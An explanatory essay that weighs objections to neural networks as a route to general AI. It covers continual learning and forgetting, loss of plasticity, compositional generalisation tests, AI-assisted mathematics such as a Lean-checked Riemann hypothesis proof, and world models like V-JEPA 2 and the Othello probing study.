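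Some systems arrange such stores to resemble human memory. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) describes agents with a small, frequently updated store of recent prompts and answers, and a second store for those that prove frequent or important. Of 310 prompts, 47.7 per cent matched an entry in the stores. The model therefore doesn't have to answer the same question repeatedly, but it gets no better at answering questions unlike those already stored.

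External memory can still achieve a great deal. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results improved enormously when the harness preserved its reasoning between moves. A much longer memory may also be feasible. Someone who reads and writes a total of 20,000 words a day gets through 5 million words in a year of 250 working days, or very roughly 7 million tokens. Behrouz and colleagues report that their experimental model Hope still answered questions well with 10 million tokens of text, although only after fine-tuning for that kind of test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, which had no such fine-tuning, failed at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, but both are old models, so we can infer little from their failure about the models of late 2026.

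A record of an experience may not replace the skill that a person gains from it. Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to by watching their feet. They could have read a full account of the method on the first day and still been unable to walk. Much of an accountant's work, by contrast, consists of rules and facts that someone can write down, so external memory will probably help more with office work than with physical work.

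Models can also struggle to learn from long prompts. Behrouz and colleagues gave models material on two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, and asked them to translate phrases into English. Ordinary in-context learning worked when the models studied only one language, which counts against Sublime's claim about unfamiliar languages. When they studied both in succession, their performance fell so far that they were relying almost entirely on what they already knew before the prompt. A longer context window would not necessarily fix this.

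Web Directions' *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* summarises Patel's suggested compromise. A model could use fine-tuning as a tool to teach itself something too large for its context window, and reinforcement learning would reward it for doing this well. An engineer would no longer need to decide when to retrain the network, but the proposal would still have to deal with the damage that retraining can do.

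### Forgetting old tasks

That damage is called catastrophic forgetting. A network stores its knowledge in weights that serve many tasks at once, and a training step changes those weights to reduce the error on a new example, regardless of the effect on old ones.

Even the single unit described earlier will forget. After one step of training, it had weights of 0.7 and 0.65 and correctly gave 2 for the inputs 1 and 2. If the next example has the inputs 2 and 1 and a right answer of 1, the unit gives 2.05. One more step of the same size changes the weights to 0.28 and 0.44, and the unit then gives exactly 1. But for the original inputs, it now gives 1.16 instead of 2.

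The unit could fit both examples with weights of 0 and 1, and training that alternates between them moves the weights steadily towards those values. Ordinary training avoids much of the problem by mixing all kinds of examples together. A model that learns from its work cannot do this as easily, because its experiences arrive in order and the old data may be enormous or no longer available.

Javed says in the interview with Sequoia Capital that updating a whole model on one new example harms what it already knows. As he understands it, the company behind the programming tool Cursor avoids this by collecting data from thousands of users or more and updating its model in large batches. He accepts that this is a form of continual learning, but all users share the result, and nobody can teach their own copy something that matters only to them.

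### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for a long time can also become worse at learning new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. The most thorough demonstration is the *Nature* paper by Dohare, Sutton and colleagues. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an early report of the same research, cites signs of the problem in earlier work on reinforcement learning, where early training sometimes harmed later training.

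Dohare and colleagues paired 1,000 classes of pictures from ImageNet to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. The researchers reset the output weights between tasks but kept the rest of the network. Since later pairs were no harder than earlier ones on average, any decline had to come from the network. Its accuracy reached up to 88 per cent on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it was close to, or even below, that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The researchers averaged the results over 30 runs and saw the same pattern across many network designs and training settings.

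They also used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated ant-like robot to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. A standard algorithm did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Even with constant friction, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every attempt. Most units in the networks had become dormant, and in the picture experiments many units duplicated one another.

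The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, is ordinary training plus a slow replacement of the least useful units. For a unit with output h and outgoing weights w, the program keeps a running score u:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

A unit scores low if it is usually inactive or if the next layer gives it little weight. Every so often the program takes the lowest-scoring unit that is not too new, gives it random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement can't affect the network's answers until training changes those weights. In the 100-object experiment, this replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates and eliminated the loss of plasticity. The ant kept improving when the researchers combined this method with a small penalty on large weights.

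This is a problem for anyone who hopes simply to leave training switched on, but it doesn't support the network thesis. Dohare and colleagues conclude that the problem is not intrinsic to deep learning. On the ImageNet tasks, even penalizing large weights, a common technique, was enough to keep the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. It is also unclear how much the problem affects LLMs. The researchers did not test any, because a systematic study would have cost too much. In a related experiment with handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity than small ones, though even the largest lost some. The researchers add that the loss may not appear over a small number of tasks, so a developer who updates an LLM a few times a year might never encounter it.

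This fix also leaves forgetting largely untested, because in the 100-object experiment the network kept training on the old objects alongside the new ones. A system learning from a single stream of experience could not do that.

### Networks that learn during use

Nested Learning, a project by Behrouz and colleagues at Google, is the most developed attempt of 2025 to deal with forgetting through network design. They start from the transformer, the design behind most LLMs. Its attention layers relate each token to the others in the context, so they respond to every new token. Its other main blocks hold most of what it learned in training and do not change during use. The project's model, Hope, adds blocks that update at speeds in between. The fast ones adapt quickly but soon lose what they have learned, while the slow ones keep it longer and can partly restore what the fast ones have lost.

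In the test with Manchu and Kalamang, a version of Hope with three extra levels of memory studied both languages in succession and did almost as well as ordinary in-context learning had done on each language alone. Behrouz and colleagues also converted existing Llama 3 models to the new design, with a further 15 billion tokens of training. They tested these on three sets of text, including customers' questions to a bank in 77 categories, which the models had to sort into categories that arrived a few at a time. Hope was more accurate on all three sets than in-context learning and two specialised methods. The conversion suggests that developers may get some of the benefit without discarding existing models.

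With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, Hope averaged 58.0 per cent on eight tests of language and common sense, against 53.4 for a comparable transformer. But when the models had to find one of several similar items in a text of 16,000 tokens, Hope scored 14.8 per cent and the transformer 61.4. A variant of Hope that keeps standard attention scored 60.8, so the new memory seems to work better as an addition to attention than as a replacement for it.

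These models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as GPT-3. No experiment followed a model through months of real work. Behrouz and colleagues say they have not solved catastrophic forgetting in general. They regard it as a natural result of compression, since a network of limited size has to lose some things to make room for others. People forget too, so AGI would not require perfect memory, but it would require a network to keep the right things. Tests with a few dozen categories or two languages can't establish that a network can do this.

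Sutton is more optimistic and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He would have the network learn a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives, and combine this with the unit replacement of continual backpropagation. This is still a research plan from a company with an interest in it, Oak Lab, which hopes to put these ideas together within a couple of years. Patel expects slower progress. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site he predicted that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that it would be real progress, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

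Javed doubts that anyone could apply Oak Lab's methods to an existing LLM, because the network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. Developers would have to train a network from scratch, as Sublime would predict, but it would still be a deep neural network.

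## Learned rules, symbols and unfamiliar problems

Sublime thinks that even a network that never stopped learning would be learning in the wrong way. He argues that gradient descent needs a goal expressed as a differentiable function, one whose rate of change a program can calculate. He expects training to settle in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error even though some distant set of weights would do better. He also sees no place for symbols or hard rules in this kind of learning.

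### Rewards that have no derivative

AlphaGo Zero learned Go from wins and losses alone, even though a win has no derivative. This works because reinforcement learning needs the derivative of the network's probabilities, not of the reward. Sublime describes AlphaGo Zero, but still asks how anyone could turn a move into a differentiable score when nobody knows the best move.

Suppose that a network chooses action a with probability π(a) and receives the reward R(a). Its expected reward is J = Σ π(a) · R(a). A change in the weights alters the probabilities but not the rewards, so

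∇J = Σ R(a) · ∇π(a)

where ∇ stands for the rates of change with respect to all the weights. For any probability, ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a) / π(a). Substituting this gives

∇J = Σ π(a) · R(a) · ∇log π(a) = E[R(a) · ∇log π(a)]

where E is the average over the network's own choices. This is the policy-gradient identity, on which Ronald Williams based a training method in 1992. A program can estimate the average by letting the network act many times and recording what happens. R enters only as a number, and nobody has to differentiate it.

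Suppose a network has a single weight θ and chooses between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0, and the probability of A is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 the network picks each action half the time. The rate of change of log p with respect to θ is 1 − p, or 0.5, so each choice of A contributes 1 × 0.5 and each choice of B contributes nothing. The average is 0.25. Direct calculation gives the same answer, because the expected reward is p, which changes at a rate of p(1 − p) = 0.25. With a step size of 1, θ rises to 0.25 and the probability of A rises to about 0.56.

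The reward of 1 could come from a won game, a program that passes its tests or a proof that another program accepts. The method learns nothing when every attempt fails. If a network solves a problem once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts will almost certainly all earn 0, and the weights won't change. Developers therefore start from a network that already succeeds sometimes, which is one reason they train it on text first.

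Sublime is right that some goals are also hard to score at all. For example, nobody can write a function that rates the wisdom of a decision. But this measurement problem would affect any learner that depends on feedback.

### Local minima

In a network with one weight, a local minimum is a shallow dip in a curve that has a deeper valley elsewhere. When there are a billion weights, a flat point traps gradient descent only if the error curves upwards in all billion directions. If it curves downwards in even one, the point is called a saddle, and training can escape in that direction. If the directions behaved like independent coin tosses, a hundred of them would all curve upwards about once in 10³⁰ cases. They are not independent, so this is only an intuition, but Yann Dauphin and colleagues supported it in 2014 with experiments on small networks, where most flat points with high error were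 saddles.

In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training pictures random labels, which could only be memorised, and standard networks still learned the label of every picture. They could not have done so if training usually got stuck in bad minima. Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir found in 2018 that bad minima were common in small networks but became much rarer when the networks had a few spare units. Large networks have many spare units, and an AGI would in any case need good weights, not the best possible ones.

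Similarly, a reinforcement learning agent that has settled on a mediocre strategy may stop trying others and so never find a better one.

Zhang's experiment also shows why the issue matters less than it seems. A network that has memorised random labels makes no errors on its training pictures but is useless on any others. The harder question is what a network does with a problem unlike those it was trained on.

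### Recombining known parts

Sublime is right that gradient descent cannot guarantee a hard rule. A network that learns from a million legal chess games will still occasionally play an illegal move. The usual remedy is ordinary software that removes illegal moves before the network chooses. Sublime's family tree of AI shows modern game programs with no symbolic ancestors, but he describes AlphaGo as a neural network combined with tree search, which is a symbolic method.

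Whether a network can learn to follow a rule is an older and deeper dispute. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out in 1988 that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". A symbolic system has this ability automatically, because it builds both sentences from the same parts by the same rule, but a network might learn one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be built to run a symbolic system, but thought the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would be only the hardware running them.

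In a 1998 demonstration, Marcus trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, the network answered 1110. The weights leading to the last output unit had been trained only to produce 0, and what the other units had learned about copying did not carry over to that unit. A person who sees the same examples usually infers the rule "repeat whatever you are given", which applies to any digit in any place. Marcus concluded that such networks interpolate, meaning they do well on cases between their training examples and badly on cases outside them.

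Modern designs are less vulnerable to this failure. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns about copying at one position also applies at the others.

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned the objection into a test called SCAN, in which a network has to translate commands in a miniature language, such as "jump twice" or "walk left and run", into a series of actions. They tested recurrent networks, the standard design for language before transformers. After training on a random 80 per cent of the 20,910 commands, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the rest right. Accuracy fell to 20.8 per cent at best when they trained networks on commands that needed up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that needed more. A child who learns a new verb can straight away follow an instruction to do it twice, but networks trained on "jump" only on its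 own, along with every kind of command for "walk", "run" and "look", got at most 1.2 per cent of the longer "jump" commands right.

Five years later, Lake and Baroni published in *Nature* a partial answer to their own challenge. They used a small, ordinary transformer but changed the training. Each of 100,000 exercises gave the network a few example phrases from a new invented language, with their meanings, and required it to interpret new phrases. Memorising any one language was useless, so the network had to learn how to work out a language from its parts. On a similar task with nonsense words and coloured circles, 25 people gave the logically correct answer 80.7 per cent of the time, and the network did about as well. Its error rate was below 1 per cent on the SCAN tests with a new word, but 100 per cent on the SCAN test with longer outputs.

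So a standard network can learn the skill that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought required built-in symbols, but this one learned it only for the kind of new problem that its training had prepared it for. Marcus could say that the network is still interpolating, only between kinds of problem rather than between individual examples. That may be true, but if the training is broad enough, it becomes hard to say which problems fall outside it.

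LLMs are trained on a much broader range of examples. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI programming model 14 worked examples and prompted it to break each command into simpler ones before translating it. It solved 99.7 per cent of SCAN's length test, compared with 16 per cent when it only reasoned step by step. SCAN is public, so it may have been in the model's training data, but that would not explain why the prompt made so much difference.

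### Apple's two studies

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple raised the same objection about LLMs. For GSM-Symbolic, they turned 100 arithmetic word problems from a popular school-level test into templates, then changed the names and numbers to produce 50 new versions of the set. A model that understood the method should do equally well on every version. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the original, and their scores varied from one version to the next.

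Some of this variation is due to chance. A model that gets 95 per cent of questions right will score differently on different sets of 100, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. GPT-4o averaged 94.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.9, as one would expect if changing the names and numbers had no effect on its accuracy. The weaker models' scores varied more, which leaves more to explain.

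A harder variant added remarks that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped to about 63 per cent, and that of OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview to about 77 per cent. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence that LLMs match patterns instead of reasoning. The models may instead have learned that school problems seldom include a number for no reason. Many schoolchildren would make the same mistake, but the study did not test people for comparison. Whatever the cause, such errors would matter in practical work such as accounting.

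In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues followed with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise in steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The reasoning models were no better than ordinary LLMs on small puzzles and clearly better on medium ones, but past a certain size both scored zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had not reached their length limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Marcus asked in a headline whether the study was a "knockout blow" for LLMs.

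Alex Lawsen of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy pointed out faults in the design in a reply. One puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution for six or more pairs with the boat that Shojaee and colleagues allowed, but they still marked models down for not solving it. The Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs takes 32,767 moves. At ten tokens a move, the answer alone would take about 330,000 tokens, and the models had a limit of 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the solution, models wrote one. He later explained that his reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, so it isn't a careful experiment either.

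The token limit can't explain every failure, because models started failing at around eight to ten discs, where the solution takes at most 1,023 moves and would fit easily. Small errors might explain more of the failures. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time will complete 255 moves without error in about 8 per cent of attempts, and 1,023 moves almost never. This would look like a sudden collapse of reasoning even though the model's accuracy on each move hadn't changed. Researchers at Cognizant and the University of Texas tested this idea later in 2025. They split a 20-disc puzzle into single moves, gave a small LLM the strategy, and had several copies vote on each move. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. With enough checking, it could evidently follow the rule, but people had chosen the strategy and divided up the work.

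Results from 2026 are harder to reconcile with the idea that networks can only interpolate. The high scores on ARC-AGI-2 are one example, because every puzzle in that test has its own rule.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for generalisation, because an open problem has no solution in anyone's training data. FrontierMath, a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, comes close to using such problems. Its hardest section, Tier 4, consists of problems that mathematicians wrote as short research projects, with answers that a program can check and that are almost impossible to guess. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had found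 mistakes in many FrontierMath problems and replaced the set with a corrected one of 43. OpenAI also paid for the original test and has access to much of it. But neither the corrections nor OpenAI's involvement could plausibly explain a rise this large.

In September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, an open problem about the equations for moving fluids. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each carrying a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's version involves a smooth outside force on the fluid. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published related results on the same day, and a quarrel over credit followed. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by computer scientists, reported that OpenAI had written its whole proof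 in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the proof had also passed checkers built by mathematicians. The magazine adds that mathematicians were still debating whether the proof answers the original question.

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that they included a step towards the Riemann hypothesis that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, called the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years. OpenAI warned that results without a computer-checked proof in Lean could contain errors. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, notes that even the computer checks can be wrong, so the number of manuscripts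 is a poor measure of how many results are sound.

Then, on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and extends to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured that all those other points have a real part of exactly 1/2. Their positions govern how evenly prime numbers are spread. If the conjecture is true, the number of primes below a trillion, which is about 37.6 billion, can differ from the standard estimate by at most about 1.1 million.

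Few people had expected a proof so soon. Tao had suggested that people and AI together might find one by 2050. Expert forecasters had given only a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

### What the Lean check establishes

Alpöge published no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean. (Many reports said that a written version ran to 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later said that he had been joking, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).) According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, Lean's elaborator, a large program, translates the code, including any shortcuts, into a minimal logical language. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from earlier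 steps and a few basic axioms, which requires no understanding of the mathematics.

A week before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean": whether the formal statement matches the famous problem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not a weaker one, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, answered all four in a joint statement on 21 November, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints.

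The formal statement was already in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have changed it to suit the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file, and two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem is exactly Mathlib's. Several checkers written in different programming languages also accepted the proof, which guards against bugs. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). His checks also covered a more general version of the hypothesis, for Dirichlet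 L-functions, but not the still broader versions that number theorists study.

All this makes an error in the proof very unlikely, but it doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge admits that he has not mastered much of the mathematics involved. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a newspaper report in which Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Others are now working to make the proof easier to understand. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut it to about 300,000 lines in a readable version and 76,000 in a compact one. The next day Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version and found no errors. He has also drafted a 265-page explanation, which still has gaps.

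By 4 December the proof had passed every completed check that anyone had reported, but no journal had published it and no mathematician claimed to understand all of it. That day the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) said the announcement had "enormous historic significance" and predicted that people would need long, hard work to understand the proof. The institute's rules for the prize require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Its president told the BBC that the rules date from a "pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

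Lean also cannot be used to determine how much of the work was Claude's and how much was Alpöge's. The two worked together for months. Alpöge chose the starting point, a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof relies on a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. By his account, which Hindustan Times summarises, he replaced the technique with a series of linked transformations, and Claude calculated how many links the argument needed and then "far outpaced" him. His employer had joined the stock market the day before, so it had good reason to welcome a story in which Claude did the hard part. Outsiders have checked the proof, so this is no reason to doubt it, but the account of who did what comes only from Alpöge.

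According to Gulf News' *Claimed proof of Riemann Hypothesis could qualify for $1 million prize*, Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP that he didn't think any human was about to find this proof. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had spent almost 12 years working on a different proof without AI, and he released his incomplete draft of over 900 pages the same day. Conrad, who once supervised him, found the draft credible, but within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

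Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. But the proof is weak evidence of this, because it needed months of expert guidance. The October manuscripts are better evidence, because OpenAI's model produced most of the results from a single prompt, as Quanta Magazine observed in an article that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

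Guidance matters less to the dispute about generalisation, because nobody had a proof for Claude to imitate. Fodor, Pylyshyn and Marcus said that people recombine known parts to reach something new and that networks don't. A number theorist quoted by Quanta said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, so a sceptic might say that Claude only recombined known mathematics. Even then, it would have done what Fodor, Pylyshyn and Marcus said networks don't do.

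### Whether proof checkers vindicate the hybrids

Marcus can still claim to be partly right. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes modern AI models as "fuzzy and statistical" and Lean's checker as an older, strictly literal style of computation. A system that combines the two looks very like the neurosymbolic hybrid that Belle and Marcus recommend.

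The checker catches mistakes that the network can't reliably catch for itself. A model that gets each step of an argument right 99 per cent of the time will complete 1,000 steps without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts. If a checker catches every wrong step and the model tries that step again, the model will finish nearly every time, with about ten extra steps. Checkers are also useful in training, because accepting or rejecting an answer can provide a reward of 1 or 0, which is all that the policy-gradient identity requires. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, using Lean to check its proofs. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, with 28 points out of 42.

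A year later, however, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points at the same competition, enough for gold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker. The problems were different, so comparing the scores doesn't measure exactly how much Lean contributes, but the results show that a network can produce long, correct arguments without it.

The division of labour in the Riemann proof also counts against a strong reading of Marcus. Lean's kernel checks proof steps but doesn't propose them, and it contains no number theory. The ideas came from Alpöge and Claude, and Mathlib supplied theorems that people had already formalised. Mathematicians use Lean too, and nobody thinks this makes them half symbolic. A system whose symbolic part only checks proofs is a hybrid in a much weaker sense than one that reasons with symbols.

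The evidence is worse for Sublime, who wrote that gradient-based learning cannot handle symbolic learning or structured data. Lean is about as symbolic and structured as anything people have invented, and networks now write millions of lines of it. Buzzard had set aside five years to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and in April 2026 he laughed when someone asked whether AI might help. De Moura told Superinteressante that, months later, AI did the job in 11 days. Perhaps gradient descent has built something like a symbolic system inside these networks. If so, Fodor and Pylyshyn would have been right that thinking requires such a system, but Sublime would still be wrong about what training can produce.

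The critics' best remaining argument concerns subjects where no program can check the answers. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. A model could then solve the hardest problems in number theory and still struggle to plan a wedding. In mathematics and programming, a program can check an answer within minutes, which helps the model both in training and while it works on a problem. A wedding planner learns whether a plan worked only on the day, and guests may be too polite to mention problems. If models depend heavily on automatic checking, they should improve more slowly where feedback is this slow and vague. If they don't, the skills they acquire in mathematics should carry over, and they should improve at a similar pace in fields without automatic checks, such as law, management and medicine.

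## World models, meaning and physical action

A system can write a proof in Lean without any contact with the physical world, because the proof consists entirely of symbols. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means. LeCun argues that an LLM cannot plan in the physical world because text doesn't teach it how that world behaves. Both objections concern what is missing from the training data, so neither counts against a neural network that learns from other kinds of data.

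### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, separate form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is the relation between those forms and what people intend to communicate with them, which is usually about something outside language, as "Open the window!" is about a window. Bender and Koller conclude that a program that only predicts text cannot learn meaning, even in principle, because it has access only to the forms.

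They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but its reply, "Cool idea, great job!", is convincing because B often said that. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't help.

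Bender and Koller gave A's question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and got "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots do much better. The octopus had overheard only two people, whereas an LLM's training text includes many descriptions of ropes, sticks and bears, which turn out to be a good substitute for seeing them. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. That may still be true, but the test has to be far more sensitive than they expected. They could reply that a system can give a useful answer without understanding it. By their definition of understanding that's true, but then their argument no longer limits which tasks a system can do, which is what matters for AGI.

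The argument also covers fewer systems than it used to. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. One of their examples is a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, so it has no access to what the programs do. Developers now give models some of that access by rewarding them for programs that run and pass tests. Many LLMs also take pictures as input. Bender and Koller allow that LLMs may become important components of a system that really understands language, so their paper doesn't support the network thesis.

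### Predicting without pixels

LeCun said at Davos in January 2026 that LLMs have done so well "because language is easy" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). An LLM can give every possible next token a probability, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. LeCun thinks current systems therefore lack a world model, an internal representation of how a situation works that lets a system predict the effects of actions. He argues that an agent cannot plan without one.

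One approach is to train a network to generate the next video frame pixel by pixel, which requires it to predict every detail. Most of the detail in a video of a field is the position of each blade of grass, which is unpredictable and rarely matters. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) states that such generative methods do not work well on data from cameras and other sensors. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what comes next that omits details like the position of each blade.

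Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version that LeCun helped to build at Meta. It works in three stages:

1. An encoder E turns video into lists of numbers, called representations. During training, a program hides parts of each video, and a predictor P has to work out the representation of the hidden parts from the visible ones. The training data included over a million hours of video.
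2. The developers freeze the encoder and train a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Given the present representation and a proposed movement, this predictor outputs the next representation.
3. To plan, a user supplies a picture of the goal. The software tries out 800 possible movements in the predictor, keeps those whose results come closest to the goal, draws new candidates around them and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

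If x is the visible part of a video and y the whole of it, the first stage reduces the error

‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖

measured only on the hidden parts. E′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The copy is there to prevent a useless solution in which the encoder gives the same numbers for every video, which would bring the error to zero. In the third stage the software minimises a similar quantity, the distance between the predicted representation and that of the goal picture.

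Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. It always moved the arm close to the target position. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and a box in 65 per cent. Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations, succeeded in 15 and 10 per cent. Each laboratory ran only ten trials per task. The system did worse at grasping alone (65 per cent for the cup and 25 for the box) than at picking up and placing the object, even though that task includes grasping. The longer task came with extra pictures of the intermediate steps, which probably helped.

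The comparison with Cosmos, a model that generates video pixels, also favours JEPA, but less clearly than it seems. Cosmos never completed the pick-and-place task and took four minutes to choose each movement, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. But Assran and colleagues had to adapt Cosmos to robot control themselves, and because it was slow, they let it consider only 80 candidates at a time instead of 800.

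V-JEPA 2 is far from being able to run a household. The researchers adjusted the camera by hand until they found a position that worked. Prediction errors build up over long plans, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. A hierarchical version called H-JEPA makes predictions on more than one timescale, which might make longer plans feasible. Most papers by AMI Labs' staff have come out of their previous jobs, but French Tech Journal (2026) describes an H-JEPA paper whose five authors all give AMI Labs as their affiliation. Constantin (2026) points out in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun is selling the alternative to the systems he criticises, so he has money at stake.

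V-JEPA 2 is a deep neural network. Its encoder and both its predictors are transformers, like most LLMs, so success for AMI Labs would count against Sublime in the wider dispute.

### A board inside the network

LeCun's claim that LLMs have no world model is hard to assess because people use the term for so many things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. But if a world is small enough, researchers can look inside a network to check whether it has a model of that world.

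Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was written as a list of squares, which did not describe the board, colours or rules. In new games, the transformer's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because another network did almost as well after training only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves.

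To test whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that uses the first network's internal numbers to classify each square as black, white or empty. It was wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time at best, compared with about 26 per cent when they applied the same method to an untrained network. A simpler, linear probe did badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, a 2023 follow-up, found that linear probes work if they classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white.

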